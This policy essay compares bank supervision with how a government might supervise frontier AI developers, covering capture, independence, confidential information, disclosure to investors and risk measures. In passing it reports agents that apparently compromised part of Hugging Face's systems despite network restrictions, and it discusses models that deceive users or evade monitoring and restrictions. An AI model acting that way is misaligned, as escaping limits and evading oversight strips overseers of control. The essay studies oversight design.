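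Tarullo doubts that examiners go easy on banks in the hope of being hired by them. Banks presumably want to hire rigorous people, and an examiner who ignores problems doesn't look rigorous. In a 2014 study, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi found that supervisors' moves into banking were consistent with a different explanation, that banks need more expertise when enforcement gets tougher.

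The career explanation might be stronger in AI. An examiner who offends one bank can apply to hundreds of others, but an AI specialist who offends two of five leading developers has lost a large part of the job market. The pay gap is also wider. Many of the best candidates would come from the developers, and they would still have friends there and perhaps shares they can't easily sell. They wouldn't necessarily be lenient, since some may have left because they thought their employer was reckless, but a supervisor should still wait a while before assigning them to their old company.

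In 2019 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the risk of capture at the OCC. The OCC keeps examiners permanently in the offices of the largest banks, whereas British supervisors mostly work from their own. The GAO found that the OCC had policies that helped limit the risk, but it did not require examiners to keep good enough records of how they reached their decisions. These records matter because examiners often discuss a finding with the bank before they make it final. If examiners drop a criticism after that discussion, a reviewer needs to know whether the bank produced new evidence or just complained.

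### What the remedies would do in AI

Bank agencies rotate examiners so that they don't get too comfortable with the banks they supervise. Wills recommends a move at least every five years, which is probably too slow for AI. An examiner assigned to a developer five years ago would have started before ChatGPT existed. Replacing the whole team every year would lose the knowledge that justifies having a team, so a supervisor might replace about a third of it each year.

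Cooling-off periods delay a supervisor's move to industry. For one year after senior bank examiners leave the government, US law bars them from working for a bank they recently oversaw. Wills suggests a ban of several years. If the ban covered only one of the five AI developers, a supervisor could still join any of the other four, which might also prefer a lenient supervisor, but a ban covering all five would discourage people from taking the job. The government could pay former staff during the ban. If 10 out of 100 staff left each year, paying each of them a year's salary at the Federal Reserve Board's average would cost about $2 million a year.

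Industry fees protect supervisors from legislators who would like to weaken them by cutting their budgets. All three US bank agencies fund themselves without annual appropriations from Congress. But an agency that depends on fees may worry about losing the firms that pay them. Before 2008, American savings banks funded the Office of Thrift Supervision, and one of them, Washington Mutual, provided more than a tenth of the agency's revenue. The agency was notably lenient with Washington Mutual, which failed in September 2008, and Congress later abolished the agency.

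If an AI supervisor charged fees to five companies of equal size, each would supply a fifth of its fee income. That wouldn't matter much if none of them could leave, but it would if they could move to another state or choose among approved private overseers. The Federal Reserve avoids this problem because it has other income. In 2024 it collected $777.7 million in supervision fees from large financial companies and passed all of it to the Treasury, so its budget did not depend on keeping them happy. An AI supervisor would need a long-term appropriation instead, or legislators could cut its budget whenever its decisions upset someone.

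Peer review means asking supervisors from another team or agency to check the work. The Federal Reserve's programme for the largest banks does something similar through committees of supervisors from different teams and specialists from other divisions, where staff can raise a tentative concern before putting it to a bank. Tarullo values this arrangement, but has heard from participants that it was growing rigid even before the recent cuts. In AI, a team that follows one developer could check the conclusions of a team that follows another, which would also show whether one company was getting easier treatment.

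Some bank agencies are moving away from these remedies. In horizontal examinations, examiners review several firms on the same question at once, which makes it harder for one team to go easy on its own bank. The Miami Herald's *Factbox-How Trump's bank regulators are paring back supervision* reports that the Federal Reserve has told staff to halt these examinations at large banks unless its leaders consider one critically necessary.

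### Why supervisors go easy in good times

Even a supervisor that no bank has captured may hesitate to stop a popular kind of lending. Tarullo points out that most regulators have some group on their side. Workers want safe factories, for example, and people who live beside a river want clean water. But hardly anyone wants banks to lend less while the economy is growing, because borrowers want credit now and a banking crisis seems far away.

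In January 2006 the bank agencies proposed guidance for banks that had concentrated their lending in commercial property. Banks and many members of Congress from both parties objected. At a hearing that September, the members complained that the agencies would damage economic growth. The agencies issued the guidance in December with reassurances that it did not set limits on lending. More than 500 banks failed over the following years, many after large losses on commercial property.

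The guidance might not have saved those banks, since it came late in the boom. Still, supervisors met a lot of resistance over a fairly mild measure that turned out to address a real problem. The episode wasn't unusual, as Tarullo cites research, based on confidential ratings, which found that examiners became stricter after periods of stress and more permissive during expansions.

Incentives inside the agencies also discourage examiners from being tough. If a bank's failure costs the deposit insurance fund more than $50 million, an inspector general must investigate how the agency supervised the bank. The prospect of an investigation ought to make examiners tougher, but examiners have told Tarullo that a failure years away seems unlikely, while the penalty for ignoring their superiors' priorities comes quickly. An examiner who requests an enforcement action and is refused may also lose authority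 over the bank once it learns of the refusal.

Strict leaders can accidentally make this worse by adding the dangers they identify to a list of priorities for examiners to work through. If something goes wrong later, examiners can show that they checked it or, if it wasn't on the list, that they followed instructions. As the list grows, they have less time to investigate unexpected risks. They may also press banks over trivial faults in listed areas, so banks can have good reason to complain about overreach even while examiners miss something serious.

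An AI supervisor would probably start with a list of known dangers, such as help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. The list is sensible, but the supervisor should reserve some staff time, say a fifth, for questions that examiners choose themselves. It might also face stronger pressure to be lenient than bank supervisors do, because AI products are useful, investors have a great deal of money at stake and politicians worry about falling behind China. But more people dislike AI than dislike mortgages, so a strict supervisor would have some allies, although many of them care more about jobs or copyright than about the risks it would monitor.

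### Independence after *Trump v. Slaughter*

Congress tried to protect some regulators from short-term pressure by barring the president from firing their leaders without a good reason. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided in June 2026, the Supreme Court struck down this protection at the Federal Trade Commission. Tarullo expects the reasoning to apply to the FDIC and the OCC. The same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court indicated that the Federal Reserve is an exception because of its particular history.

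Putting AI supervision inside the Federal Reserve might not give it that protection. In a footnote in *Cook*, the Court said it was not suggesting that Congress could give the Federal Reserve new regulatory powers with little connection to monetary policy, and supervising AI developers has almost no connection to it. A new federal AI agency would therefore probably answer to the president, even if Congress wrote independence into its founding statute.

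Career staff have also become easier to fire. In June 2026 a presidential order removed civil service protections from about 8,000 federal workers. The order was meant for people who shape policy, but it included some of the OCC's top bank examiners, according to Bloomberg Law's *Wall Street Regulators Targeted in Trump’s Workforce Order* (2026). Examiners who can lose their jobs over unpopular findings have more reason to avoid making them.

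State supervisors partly solve the problem of independence, because the president can't dismiss them. New York's new office could keep asking questions after a federal agency had stopped. But governors face pressure from industry too, and Congress could override the states by law.

### When a government uses its power against a company

Political control can also make oversight too harsh. The clearest recent case in AI began with a contract dispute in which Anthropic wanted assurances that the US military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of defence work.

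Courts ruled differently on two versions of the designation, which rested on different laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

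The appeals ruling could mean that one part of the government requires developers to be able to influence their models while another part treats that ability as a threat. Almost any company that hosts and updates its own models has this ability, and a safety supervisor would normally want the company to keep it, so that the company can correct a fault or switch a model off.

The Pentagon acted as a customer, not a supervisor, so the case is not direct evidence of how an AI supervisor would behave. But a supervisor could apply similar pressure less visibly. The Pentagon's designation was public, and Anthropic could challenge it in court. If a supervisor delayed a release for political reasons, the company would struggle to prove the motive.

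One useful safeguard in banking is a federal law that forbids the Treasury secretary to intervene in any matter before the Comptroller of the Currency, including enforcement against a bank, unless another law allows it. A law on AI supervision could apply the same ban to every department that buys AI systems, and require supervisors to record any contact from political officials about a particular company. The president could still replace the head of the supervisory agency, but would have to do so in public.

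Avoiding vague grounds for criticism also helps keep a supervisor independent. American examiners used to mark banks down for "reputational risk", and banks complained that this let examiners object to almost anything. Trump has accused banks of using it as an excuse to refuse conservative customers, which the banks deny. The agencies have now stopped policing reputational risk. If an AI supervisor could act on a similarly broad idea, such as public trust, whichever party held power would be tempted to use it as a political tool.

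### Contractors and private auditors

A supervisor that can't hire enough experts could pay outside evaluators to run tests. Independent groups such as METR, which reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports in 2026, already have some of the relevant skill. These groups can set their own salaries and start work quickly. But a small group that depends on developers for access to their models may not want to offend them, so the government should guarantee access and pay for the evaluations. The government would also need enough experts of its own to judge the quality of the work, and officials would still have to decide how to act on the results.

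Licensed private auditors could take on more routine work. Under the Illinois law each developer will hire its own auditor, an arrangement that has caused problems in accounting. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services, and Andersen approved accounts that were badly misleading. The risk of losing a licence gives auditors a reason to be strict even when they might lose a client, but licensing helps less if regulators discover bad audits only after a disaster.

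British financial regulators use a better arrangement. They can require a firm to pay for a report by an outside expert, known as a skilled person. The regulator sets the questions and can choose the expert, which stops the firm from picking someone likely to give a favorable answer. An AI supervisor could use such reports to examine, for example, whether a developer's security would stop a foreign intelligence service, without employing a large security team all year.

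The Federal Reserve is relying more on banks' own auditors. Examiners are to accept an internal audit department's conclusion that the bank has fixed a problem if the department is good enough, according to the Miami Herald. That saves time, but the people checking the fix then work for the bank that made the mistake. Relying on internal checks would be especially risky in AI, where companies' safety teams are young and there is no agreement on what makes a good one.

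### Using AI to supervise

Tarullo considers AI the best hope for fixing bank supervision, though he admits this is speculative. He proposes that an agency build its own model and give it banks' reports, market data and confidential supervisory information, including written material that current statistical models can't use. The model would flag unusual patterns and possible weaknesses. Examiners would have to investigate each one and record their conclusions, and their superiors would have to record whether they agreed.

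Much of the benefit of using a model to flag problems would come from the records. An examiner who raises an unpopular concern risks a rebuff, but a model has no career to protect. The records would also show who had dismissed the model's warning, so investigators could identify them after a failure.

Without that second step, better detection might achieve little. Federal Reserve staff already used a model that had indicated a possible liquidity problem at Silicon Valley Bank, but nobody followed up.

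This method would in some ways work better at AI companies than at banks. AI companies' systems produce far more logs, code and test results than 100 people could read, and much of this material is text that a language model can search. An AI tool could look for signs that a model had evaded a restriction, or compare what a developer told its board with what it told the supervisor.

But Tarullo's model would be trained partly on which bank practices later led to trouble. Banking has thousands of firms and hundreds of failures, while AI has a handful of leading developers and few incidents. A tool trained on so few cases would probably be better at finding known problems than at predicting new ones.

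The supervisor might also have to buy its AI tool from a company it supervises. A developer's model could share the faults of the systems it was checking or rate its maker's evidence too favorably, and the supervisor might not notice either problem. The supervisor could run models from two or more developers on its own computers and have people investigate where the results differ. It should also occasionally plant known faults in the material the tools review, to test whether the tools find them and whether examiners follow up.

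## Getting private information and keeping it secret

A supervisor needs records that a company would not normally show anyone. Federal law lets American bank examiners look into all of a bank's affairs, so a bank can't withhold a loan file just because it is embarrassing. Banks and agencies still argue about whether examiners can demand to see the legal advice a bank has received. But since 2006, a bank that shows its supervisor a lawyer's memo has kept its right to withhold that memo from everyone else. AI developers have no equivalent protection, so if a developer showed a supervisor a frank legal memo about a dangerous model, people suing the developer might be able to demand a copy.

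### What a bank may not reveal

Confidential supervisory information includes examination reports, letters between examiners and the bank, and agencies' internal memos about the bank. The OCC (2026) describes its current secrecy rules in an August 2026 proposal to change them. An examination report is the OCC's property even when it is in the bank's files. The bank can show it to its directors, employees, lawyers and auditors, and to some consultants, if they need it for the bank's business. The bank needs the OCC's approval to show the report to almost anyone else, including a company that wants to buy the bank. The report remains confidential after the bank has closed.

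Members of the public can't get these records through the Freedom of Information Act either. Exemption 8 covers records of examinations of financial institutions, and Exemption 5 covers certain internal government memos. A new AI agency couldn't use Exemption 8, because AI developers aren't financial institutions. It could use the exemption for trade secrets and confidential business information, but Congress would probably have to write a new exemption to protect the agency's records as broadly as those of the banking agencies.

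In court, agencies can invoke the bank examination privilege. In 1992, when shareholders suing a bank requested supervisory records, a federal appeals court in Washington held that the privilege protects examiners' opinions and recommendations but not purely factual material. A judge can override the privilege for good cause, after considering how relevant the records are, whether the same evidence is available elsewhere, and whether disclosure would make officials more timid. Only the agency can waive the privilege, so a bank can't waive it to defend itself with a favorable report.

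People who leak can face serious penalties. The FDIC (1992) warned outside auditors that they risked fines and criminal charges if they leaked. In 2014 a Goldman Sachs banker who had once worked at the New York Fed got confidential documents from an employee there. Both men pleaded guilty to a criminal charge, and Goldman later paid $50 million to New York's financial regulator and $36.3 million to the Federal Reserve.

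The OCC now wants to relax some of these rules, and the FDIC proposed similar changes in June 2026. *FDIC and OCC Propose New Frameworks for Disclosure of Confidential Supervisory Information* (2026), a comparison by the law firm Simpson Thacher, explains that the proposals would let banks share supervisory information with affiliates, many contractors, candidates for top jobs and a few potential merger partners without asking first. Most recipients outside the bank's corporate group would have to sign a confidentiality agreement. The OCC would also drop its rule's reference to criminal penalties, partly because recent court decisions have made it less clear when prosecutors could bring charges.

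The public would gain less. Under the OCC's proposal, anyone who requests a record at least 25 years old would normally get it. But a bank could give much newer information, such as an examiner's complaint from a few months earlier, to a trade association for use in lobbying if the association signed a confidentiality agreement.

### Candour and its cost

Secrecy is supposed to make banks and examiners more candid with each other. A bank's risk manager might admit to an examiner that the bank doesn't trust its own estimate of its losses, but would be unlikely to say so if depositors could read it the next day. The examiner can criticise the bank bluntly without starting a run. The OCC gives both reasons for keeping most of its information confidential, though it thinks the current rules put too much weight on secrecy.

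There is little direct evidence of how much candour would suffer if supervisors published more. Since 2020 the European Central Bank has published how much extra capital it requires from individual large banks, an amount that depends partly on its private assessment of each one. Its supervision hasn't collapsed as a result, but a single number reveals much less than an examination report, so this doesn't show that publishing the reports would be harmless.

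The drawback of secrecy is easier to see. When Silicon Valley Bank failed, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks. Depositors learned this only when the Federal Reserve published its review seven weeks later. If they had known in 2022, some would probably have withdrawn their money. Those withdrawals might have forced an earlier and cheaper closure, or destroyed a bank that could still have fixed its problems.

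Publishing information also doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. Tarullo points out that analysts already knew about the bank's large unrecognised losses on bonds. Its big depositors mostly seemed unconcerned until the bank announced that it needed more capital, and within days they rushed to withdraw their money.

Preventing runs is a much weaker reason for secrecy in AI than in banking. Losing customers over a bad safety report doesn't make a developer's models more dangerous, whereas losing depositors does weaken a bank. An AI supervisor would still need secrecy to encourage candour and to keep attackers from learning about faults the developer hasn't fixed, but these reasons don't justify withholding a finding just because it would hurt sales.

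### What an AI supervisor would ask for

Supervisors could sensibly start with the evidence that the developer itself uses to decide that a model is safe. If its safety team bases that decision on a set of test results, supervisors should see the full results as well as the summary. Some kinds of evidence would do much more damage than others if they leaked.

| Evidence | What a supervisor could learn | Damage from a leak |
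|---|---|---|
| Evaluation results | Whether a model can help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon | Low for most scores, but high for the prompts and answers behind them |
| Reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working on a problem | Whether a model considered deceiving its users or evading a restriction | Moderate, since rivals could train their own models on them |
| Logs of internal use | What the company lets its newest models do, and with whose approval | High, since they contain code and research plans |
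| Incident files | What went wrong, who noticed and how long they took to respond | High until the company fixes the fault, then usually lower |
| Access to a model without its usual safeguards | What a criminal could do after getting round the safeguards | Very high if an outsider obtained the login |
| Model weights | Whether the model's internal workings support the company's claims about it | Extreme, since a thief could run the model indefinitely |

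Logs of customers' conversations are also sensitive, and the developer should remove names before supervisors read them. Supervisors might occasionally need training data, such as to check whether someone had planted harmful examples in it. They would rarely need the exact training methods, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets.

Information about a test can be harmless or dangerous depending on how detailed it is. "The model completed 14 of 20 steps in a simulated attack on a power company" is useful to a legislator but wouldn't help a criminal much. The full transcript might show the criminal how to carry out the attack. A supervisor could therefore keep the score in its own files and read the transcript on the AI company's computers.

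### Hackers in the supervisor's email

On 11 February 2025, Microsoft told the OCC about unusual activity on an administrative account. According to a letter the OCC (2025) sent to bank chief executives, an intruder had used the account to read employees' emails and attachments. The OCC disabled the account the next day.

*Hackers spied on 100 U.S. bank regulators' emails for over a year* (Murphy and Bleiberg, 2025) reported that the breach of the OCC's email went back to May 2023 and covered about 103 mailboxes and 150,000 emails. The OCC's first public notice, on 26 February, mentioned only a limited number of accounts. In April the OCC (2025) told Congress that the emails included highly sensitive information about banks' finances. The agency's acting head blamed long-standing organisational weaknesses and promised accountability for any internal warnings that staff had missed.

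Some banks learned from the news how serious the breach was. *Banks limit information sharing with regulator after major breach* (Robertson, Bleiberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon stopped sending the OCC information electronically. Banks regularly give the agency reports on weaknesses in their computer systems, which a hacker could use to plan an attack. A former OCC lawyer called the banks' response a breakdown of the agency's authority to examine them. Citigroup, which was under a formal OCC order at the time, kept sending information. The breach exposed the OCC's confidential information and also made some banks less cooperative.

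OCC examiners who worked inside the banks still had access to what they needed, and the agencies have since moved further towards inspecting records where they are kept. The Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC's *Statement regarding Coordinated Federal Banking Agency Approach* (2026), issued in July, lets a bank identify documents it considers highly sensitive, such as network diagrams. Examiners can then read them at the bank or on its systems, or accept a redacted version. They can still take a copy if they need one for the record and their superiors approve. The agencies also promised that, after a serious breach, they would tell the affected banks within 72 hours of identifying them.

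The industry wants to go further. *Strengthening Sensitive Data Sharing Practices Between Supervised Institutions and Financial Regulators* (2026), from SIFMA, a trade association for banks and securities firms, recommends that regulators view most sensitive material through systems the firm controls, where the firm could block copying and record who viewed each page. SIFMA thinks some material, including the results of simulated attacks on a bank's computers, should never leave the firm.

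SIFMA is right that every extra copy of confidential information gives thieves another chance to steal it, but some of its proposals would make supervision worse. It argues that the harm from leaked succession plans outweighs any examiner's need to see them. But when Silicon Valley Bank went without a chief risk officer for most of 2022, an examiner would have had good reason to ask who would take over. A firm that records every page its examiners view can also work out what they suspect and prepare its answers.

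An AI supervisor could limit these problems by having someone outside the company keep the viewing records. It could also calculate a digital fingerprint of each file its staff read, which is a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file but can't be used to reconstruct the contents. If the company later produced a different version of an incident report, the fingerprints wouldn't match. The company would have to keep the originals for several years, since the supervisor couldn't check a fingerprint without the file.

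### Why supervisors shouldn't hold the weights

The case for inspecting material at the company is clearest for model weights. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters, which at one byte each take up about 671 gigabytes and fit on a portable drive. A thief who copied a private model of that size could run it without the developer's monitoring and remove its safeguards with further training. The developer couldn't make the stolen weights stop working, whereas a bank can change the passwords and repair the weaknesses described in a stolen report.

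Suppose a developer has a 1 percent chance each year of having its model's weights stolen, and a supervisor that holds a copy has a 3 percent chance. If the risks are independent, the yearly chance that somebody steals the weights rises from 1 percent to about 4 percent. These numbers are invented, but the supervisor's risk might well be higher than the developer's, because the supervisor would probably have a smaller security budget. It would also be a more attractive target, because if it held the weights of five leading models, a single break-in could expose all of them.

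Supervisors can avoid this by testing the model on the developer's own hardware. If they need to study its internal workings, they can run their software there and take away only the results. This also saves them from buying enough expensive chips to run every company's largest model.

On-site inspection has its own weaknesses. The developer might show examiners a safer model than the one its staff actually use, so examiners should compare the fingerprints of both models' weights. Supervisors also have secrets to protect. If they run confidential test questions on the developer's computers, the developer could save the questions and train its next model to answer them. Supervisors could run the tests on a locked-down machine that the developer can't read, or replace the questions after each examination. Replacing them is simpler, but it makes results harder to compare from year to year.

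### California's filings and the Mythos briefing

Under SB 53, large developers normally send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally every three months, although they can propose another reasonable schedule. The law exempts both these summaries and reports of serious incidents from public records requests. The office must limit access to staff who need the information, and from 2027 it must publish a yearly report on incidents without identifying the companies.

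This resembles the secrecy of bank supervision, but the state gets much less in return because it has little right to ask for the documents behind a worrying summary. The developer, however, still owns what it sends and can publish its own summary whenever it likes, while a bank can't publish an examination report.

Officials also obtained private information about AI when Anthropic briefed them on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it chose not to release publicly. Anthropic's tests had found thousands of unknown security flaws in widely used software. According to *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, an article in Notice & Comment by the law student Ovais Rehman Shah, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell then privately briefed the heads of Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo on 7 April 2026.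 The head of JPMorgan was invited but couldn't attend.

The meeting produced no written record and no public statement. On the same day, Anthropic announced the model and a programme for giving selected companies access to it, so the basic danger was not secret. But people who were not at the meeting cannot check what the officials added, or whether they gave the banks good advice. Thousands of smaller banks use much of the same software and had to rely on the public announcement.

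Shah argues that the lack of a record also creates a legal problem for the banks. Directors have a legal duty to respond to serious warnings. If hackers later broke into one of these banks, its shareholders might claim that the board had ignored a warning from the country's two most senior financial officials, and neither side could easily prove what the officials had said. Shah proposes that officials give each bank a confidential written summary, which its risk committee would have to consider. A court might later order the summary's release, and that possibility might make officials speak less freely. Still, a short note of the facts and the recommended actions seems worth that risk, because without one the banks must rely on what a few busy executives remember.

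### When a supervised company has shareholders

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. According to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), the base offering was 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion, and the company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the close of the first day. An AI supervisor would now have to consider what Anthropic's public shareholders are entitled to know.

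American law requires a listed company to publish only some of what interests investors. The company has to file regular reports, disclose certain events within four business days and avoid statements that mislead people by leaving something out. The rules are stricter when it sells new shares. If the offering document omits a material fact that the law requires, or that readers need to avoid being misled, buyers can sue the company even if it didn't intend to deceive them. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. When an event is uncertain, courts consider how likely it is and how much it would matter.

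Suppose a supervisor tells Anthropic in confidence that its next model may be able to evade monitoring. Anthropic thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the supervisor will delay the launch, and that a delay would reduce the company's value by 5 percent. The expected loss is 0.5 percent of the company's $1.75 trillion value, or $8.75 billion. The sum is large, but share prices often move by more than 0.5 percent in a day, so lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether the warning is material. If the supervisor then orders the delay, the expected loss rises to 5 percent, or $87.5 billion, and it would be very hard to argue that investors wouldn't care.

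Banks usually handle this conflict by disclosing the underlying problem without mentioning the examiner. A bank with poor controls against money laundering can say its controls need work and will cost more, without revealing its rating. Anthropic could similarly announce it had postponed the launch because of a safety problem. It couldn't say that it wanted more time to improve the design, and its executives would have to stop telling investors that the launch was on schedule.

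This works less well when the company knows about the problem only because the supervisor found it. The OCC's proposal would help banks a little, because it says documents a bank creates for its own business don't become confidential just because the OCC has a copy. An AI law should go further and state that supervisory secrecy never prevents a company from disclosing facts that securities law requires it to disclose. Otherwise, a company might use the secrecy rules as an excuse for hiding bad news from investors. The supervisor's opinions and ratings could stay private.

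Sometimes immediate disclosure would help attackers. Listed companies already have to report a material cyberattack within four business days of deciding it is material, but the US attorney general can delay the report if it would seriously endanger national security or public safety. The same procedure could cover a fault in an AI model. During the delay, the company shouldn't sell new shares, and executives who knew about the fault shouldn't trade the ones they own. Under that rule, Anthropic would have had to postpone its flotation if a supervisor had found such a fault in October 2026 and the delay had lasted into late November. Otherwise, investors would have bought about $81 billion of shares without knowing about the fault.

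Supervisors' staff would need similar limits. They would know about a delay before the market did, so the law should bar them from owning or trading AI companies' shares. A hacker who read their email could trade on the same information. If a breach exposed important information about a listed developer, the developer might have to report it to investors. S&P Global noted that banks might have to do this after the attack on the OCC.

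### What to publish and when

A supervisor should publish formal orders as soon as it issues them, as bank agencies generally do with final orders. If it bans a company from using a model internally, the public should know about the ban and the general reason. It should also say promptly if a company refuses to give examiners access. Neither announcement needs to include anything that would help an attacker.

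Exploitable faults should stay private until the company has had time to fix them. Google's Project Zero, which looks for security flaws in other companies' software, normally gives those companies 90 days before it publishes the details. An AI supervisor could start with the same period and make exceptions, because retraining a model may take longer than repairing a program. People who need to protect themselves should hear sooner. For example, if a model can break into a common type of hospital software, the software's maker and the hospitals need a private warning straight away.

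Some material should stay secret for much longer. Model weights and instructions for making a weapon don't become safe to publish after 90 days, and the names of employees who reported a problem may never be. Supervisors can still describe what they found in general terms. They can also publish their methods, as the Federal Reserve has begun to do with its stress-test models, as long as they keep the exact test questions secret.

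It is hardest to decide when to publish ordinary criticism, such as examiners' findings that a company's safety team is too small or that managers ignored its advice. Publishing these findings immediately might make staff less willing to talk to examiners, but keeping them secret for 25 years would make them useless to voters and investors. A reasonable compromise is to publish a summary after a year, or sooner if the company misses the deadline for fixing the problem. This would give the company a reason to act quickly.

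Even a good summary leaves things out. METR, for example, based part of its review of Anthropic's risk report on examples that the public version omits. An outside auditor such as the GAO should therefore be able to read the complete files and tell Congress whether the supervisor is withholding too much. Every secret finding should also have a publication date from the start. To postpone it, supervisors should have to persuade an official who doesn't work on that company and record the reason in writing.

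## Choosing what to measure when there is no equivalent of bank capital

Access to a company's files is only useful if supervisors know which numbers in them matter. Banking, like AI, has no direct measure of danger. Tarullo explains that this is why regulators rely on stand-ins such as capital, and why supervisors look for cases where the stand-ins mislead. The lack of a direct measure is therefore no reason to give up on measurement in AI. But it isn't clear that AI has a stand-in as good as capital, and even capital has been fairly easy to game.

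### How a capital ratio goes wrong

Suppose a bank has $8 million in capital and $100 million in assets. It holds $20 million in government bonds with a risk weight of zero, $40 million in mortgages with a weight of 50 percent and $40 million in business loans with a weight of 100 percent. Its risk-weighted assets are 0 + 20 + 40 = $60 million, and its capital ratio is 8 ÷ 60, or 13.3 percent. If it sells the bonds and lends the money to businesses, its risk-weighted assets rise to $80 million and the ratio falls to 10 percent. The regulator intended the ratio to fall when a bank becomes riskier in this way.

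Now suppose the bank keeps the bonds and promises its customers $40 million in credit lines. Under the first Basel rules, thirteen-month lines would add $20 million to its risk-weighted assets and cut the ratio to 10 percent. 364-day lines would add nothing, so the ratio would stay at 13.3 percent even though customers could borrow just as much.

The ratio can also mislead even when nobody is trying to get around the rules. A 50 percent weight for mortgages makes sense only if banks check that borrowers can repay, but a bank that stops checking keeps the same weight. Tarullo's other example is the top-rated mortgage securities that banks held before the 2008 crisis, which had very low weights because specialist insurers guaranteed them. Some of those insurers had little other business and couldn't pay when the housing market fell.

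Regulators let some large banks calculate certain risks with their own models, which gives the banks a chance to choose favourable assumptions. The Basel Committee responded with an output floor, which prevents a bank from using a figure for risk-weighted assets below 72.5 percent of what the standard weights would produce. If the bank in the example used a model that put its risk-weighted assets at $36 million, its ratio would be 22.2 percent without the floor. The floor is 72.5 percent of $60 million, or $43.5 million, which lowers the ratio to 18.4 percent, still higher than it would be under the standard weights.

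A floor doesn't help when the standard weights are wrong. The 364-day credit lines had a standard weight of zero, so a floor of 72.5 percent of the standard figure would also have been zero for them. Regulators also use a cruder measure, the leverage ratio, which is capital divided by total unweighted assets. For this bank it is 8 percent whether the bank holds bonds or business loans. That makes it a poor main measure, but a bank can't improve it by persuading someone that its assets are safe. A simple leverage ratio would have missed the credit lines too, because a promise to lend isn't an asset until the customer borrows.

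### Mehta's three measures

Bank capital absorbs losses. It also makes risk expensive, because riskier assets require more capital. Money can't absorb the harm from a dangerous model, so only the second function has a plausible equivalent in AI. Mehta proposes that a developer using a riskier model internally should have to spend more time and money on safety, commission more independent audits and restrict what the model can do. Three measures would determine how demanding these requirements are.

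Effective Compute-at-Risk estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do:

Effective Compute-at-Risk = C × A × R

C is the computing power used to train the model. A is its autonomy, on a scale where the most autonomous system in the industry scores 1. R is its reach, the share of other systems and users it could affect, compared with the most widely deployed model.

Cumulative Red-Team Hours measures how thoroughly experts have tried to make the model misbehave. Each tester's hours count for less if the tester is less independent or has less access:

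Cumulative Red-Team Hours = the sum, over all testers, of hours × independence × access

Mehta's provisional access weights are 1.0 for a tester who can study the model's internal workings, 0.7 for one who can retrain it, 0.4 for one who can send it unusually large numbers of questions and 0.2 for one with ordinary outside access.

The Alignment Robustness Score rates a model from 0 to 1 using a standard set of hostile prompts and long tasks. A model scores high if it consistently refuses dangerous requests, follows its developer's policies and avoids misusing its tools, even in unfamiliar conditions. Mehta doesn't give a formula for combining these results into one score.

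Mehta applies the measures to an imaginary Model X, a research agent that about 400 people use inside a large AI company. Its training took 3 × 10^26 operations. Its autonomy is probably 0.70 but could be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.85. Its reach is probably 0.15 but could be from 0.10 to 0.25, because other systems use the code it writes. Multiplying the training operations by the most likely values for autonomy and reach gives a score of 3.15 × 10^25. Mehta instead uses the upper ends of the ranges, so that companies don't benefit from revealing little. The resulting score of 6.38 × 10^25 puts Model X in the strictest tier, which has an illustrative threshold of 5 × 10^25.

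The table shows what happens to that result when one input changes.

| Change | Effective Compute-at-Risk | Strictest tier? |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 6.38 × 10^25 | Yes |
| The company proves that autonomy is exactly 0.70 | 5.25 × 10^25 | Yes |
| The company proves that reach is exactly 0.15 | 3.83 × 10^25 | No |
| Training took 2 × 10^26 operations | 4.25 × 10^25 | No |
| Training took 10^26 operations | 2.13 × 10^25 | No |
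| A rival builds a system twice as autonomous as any before, which halves Model X's autonomy score | 3.19 × 10^25 | No |

Mehta attributes the wide range on autonomy to the company revealing only some of the tools the model could use. But the second row shows that Model X would have stayed in the strictest tier even if the company had revealed the rest. The uncertainty about reach matters more, and reach is hard to estimate because it depends on how other people's systems use the model's work.

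The last row is more worrying. Model X hasn't changed, but it gets lighter treatment because a rival has built something more autonomous. Mehta chose relative scales so that the measure would keep up with the industry. Relative scales help a supervisor decide which models deserve the most attention today, but a falling score wouldn't mean a model had become safer.

Multiplying the inputs also means that a powerful model scores close to zero if it is completely isolated. Mehta would prevent this by giving capable models a minimum value for reach, which would have to be fairly high. The OpenAI agents that compromised part of Hugging Face's systems in 2026 were working under network restrictions, so a scorer would probably have given them a very low reach until they got out.

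The weighted total of testing hours is also sensitive to the weights. Model X's developer tested it for 1,200 hours with full access, but an independence weight of 0.3 reduces these to 360. Contractors' 400 hours count as 196, and a government institute's 80 hours count as 32. The total is 588, below Mehta's illustrative minimum of 1,000. If the developer's independence weight were 0.65, the total would be 1,008 and the model would pass. Even at 0.3, the developer could reach the minimum with 1,374 more hours of its own testing, which is less than a year's work for one employee.

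Mehta suggests discounting hours that duplicate other testing, which would help. The supervisor would also need a rule for automated testing, because the measure counts experts' hours. A developer can run thousands of AI testers at once, and an hour of testing by one of them may be worth much more or much less than an hour of testing by a person.

Model X scores 0.62 for robustness, below the illustrative minimum of 0.75, because it behaves well on short prompts but less well on long tasks. Suppose it scored 0.90 on short prompts and 0.34 on long tasks. Whether it passes would then depend partly on how the test mixes the two. An equal mix gives 0.62, which fails, but four short prompts for every long task give 0.79, which passes.

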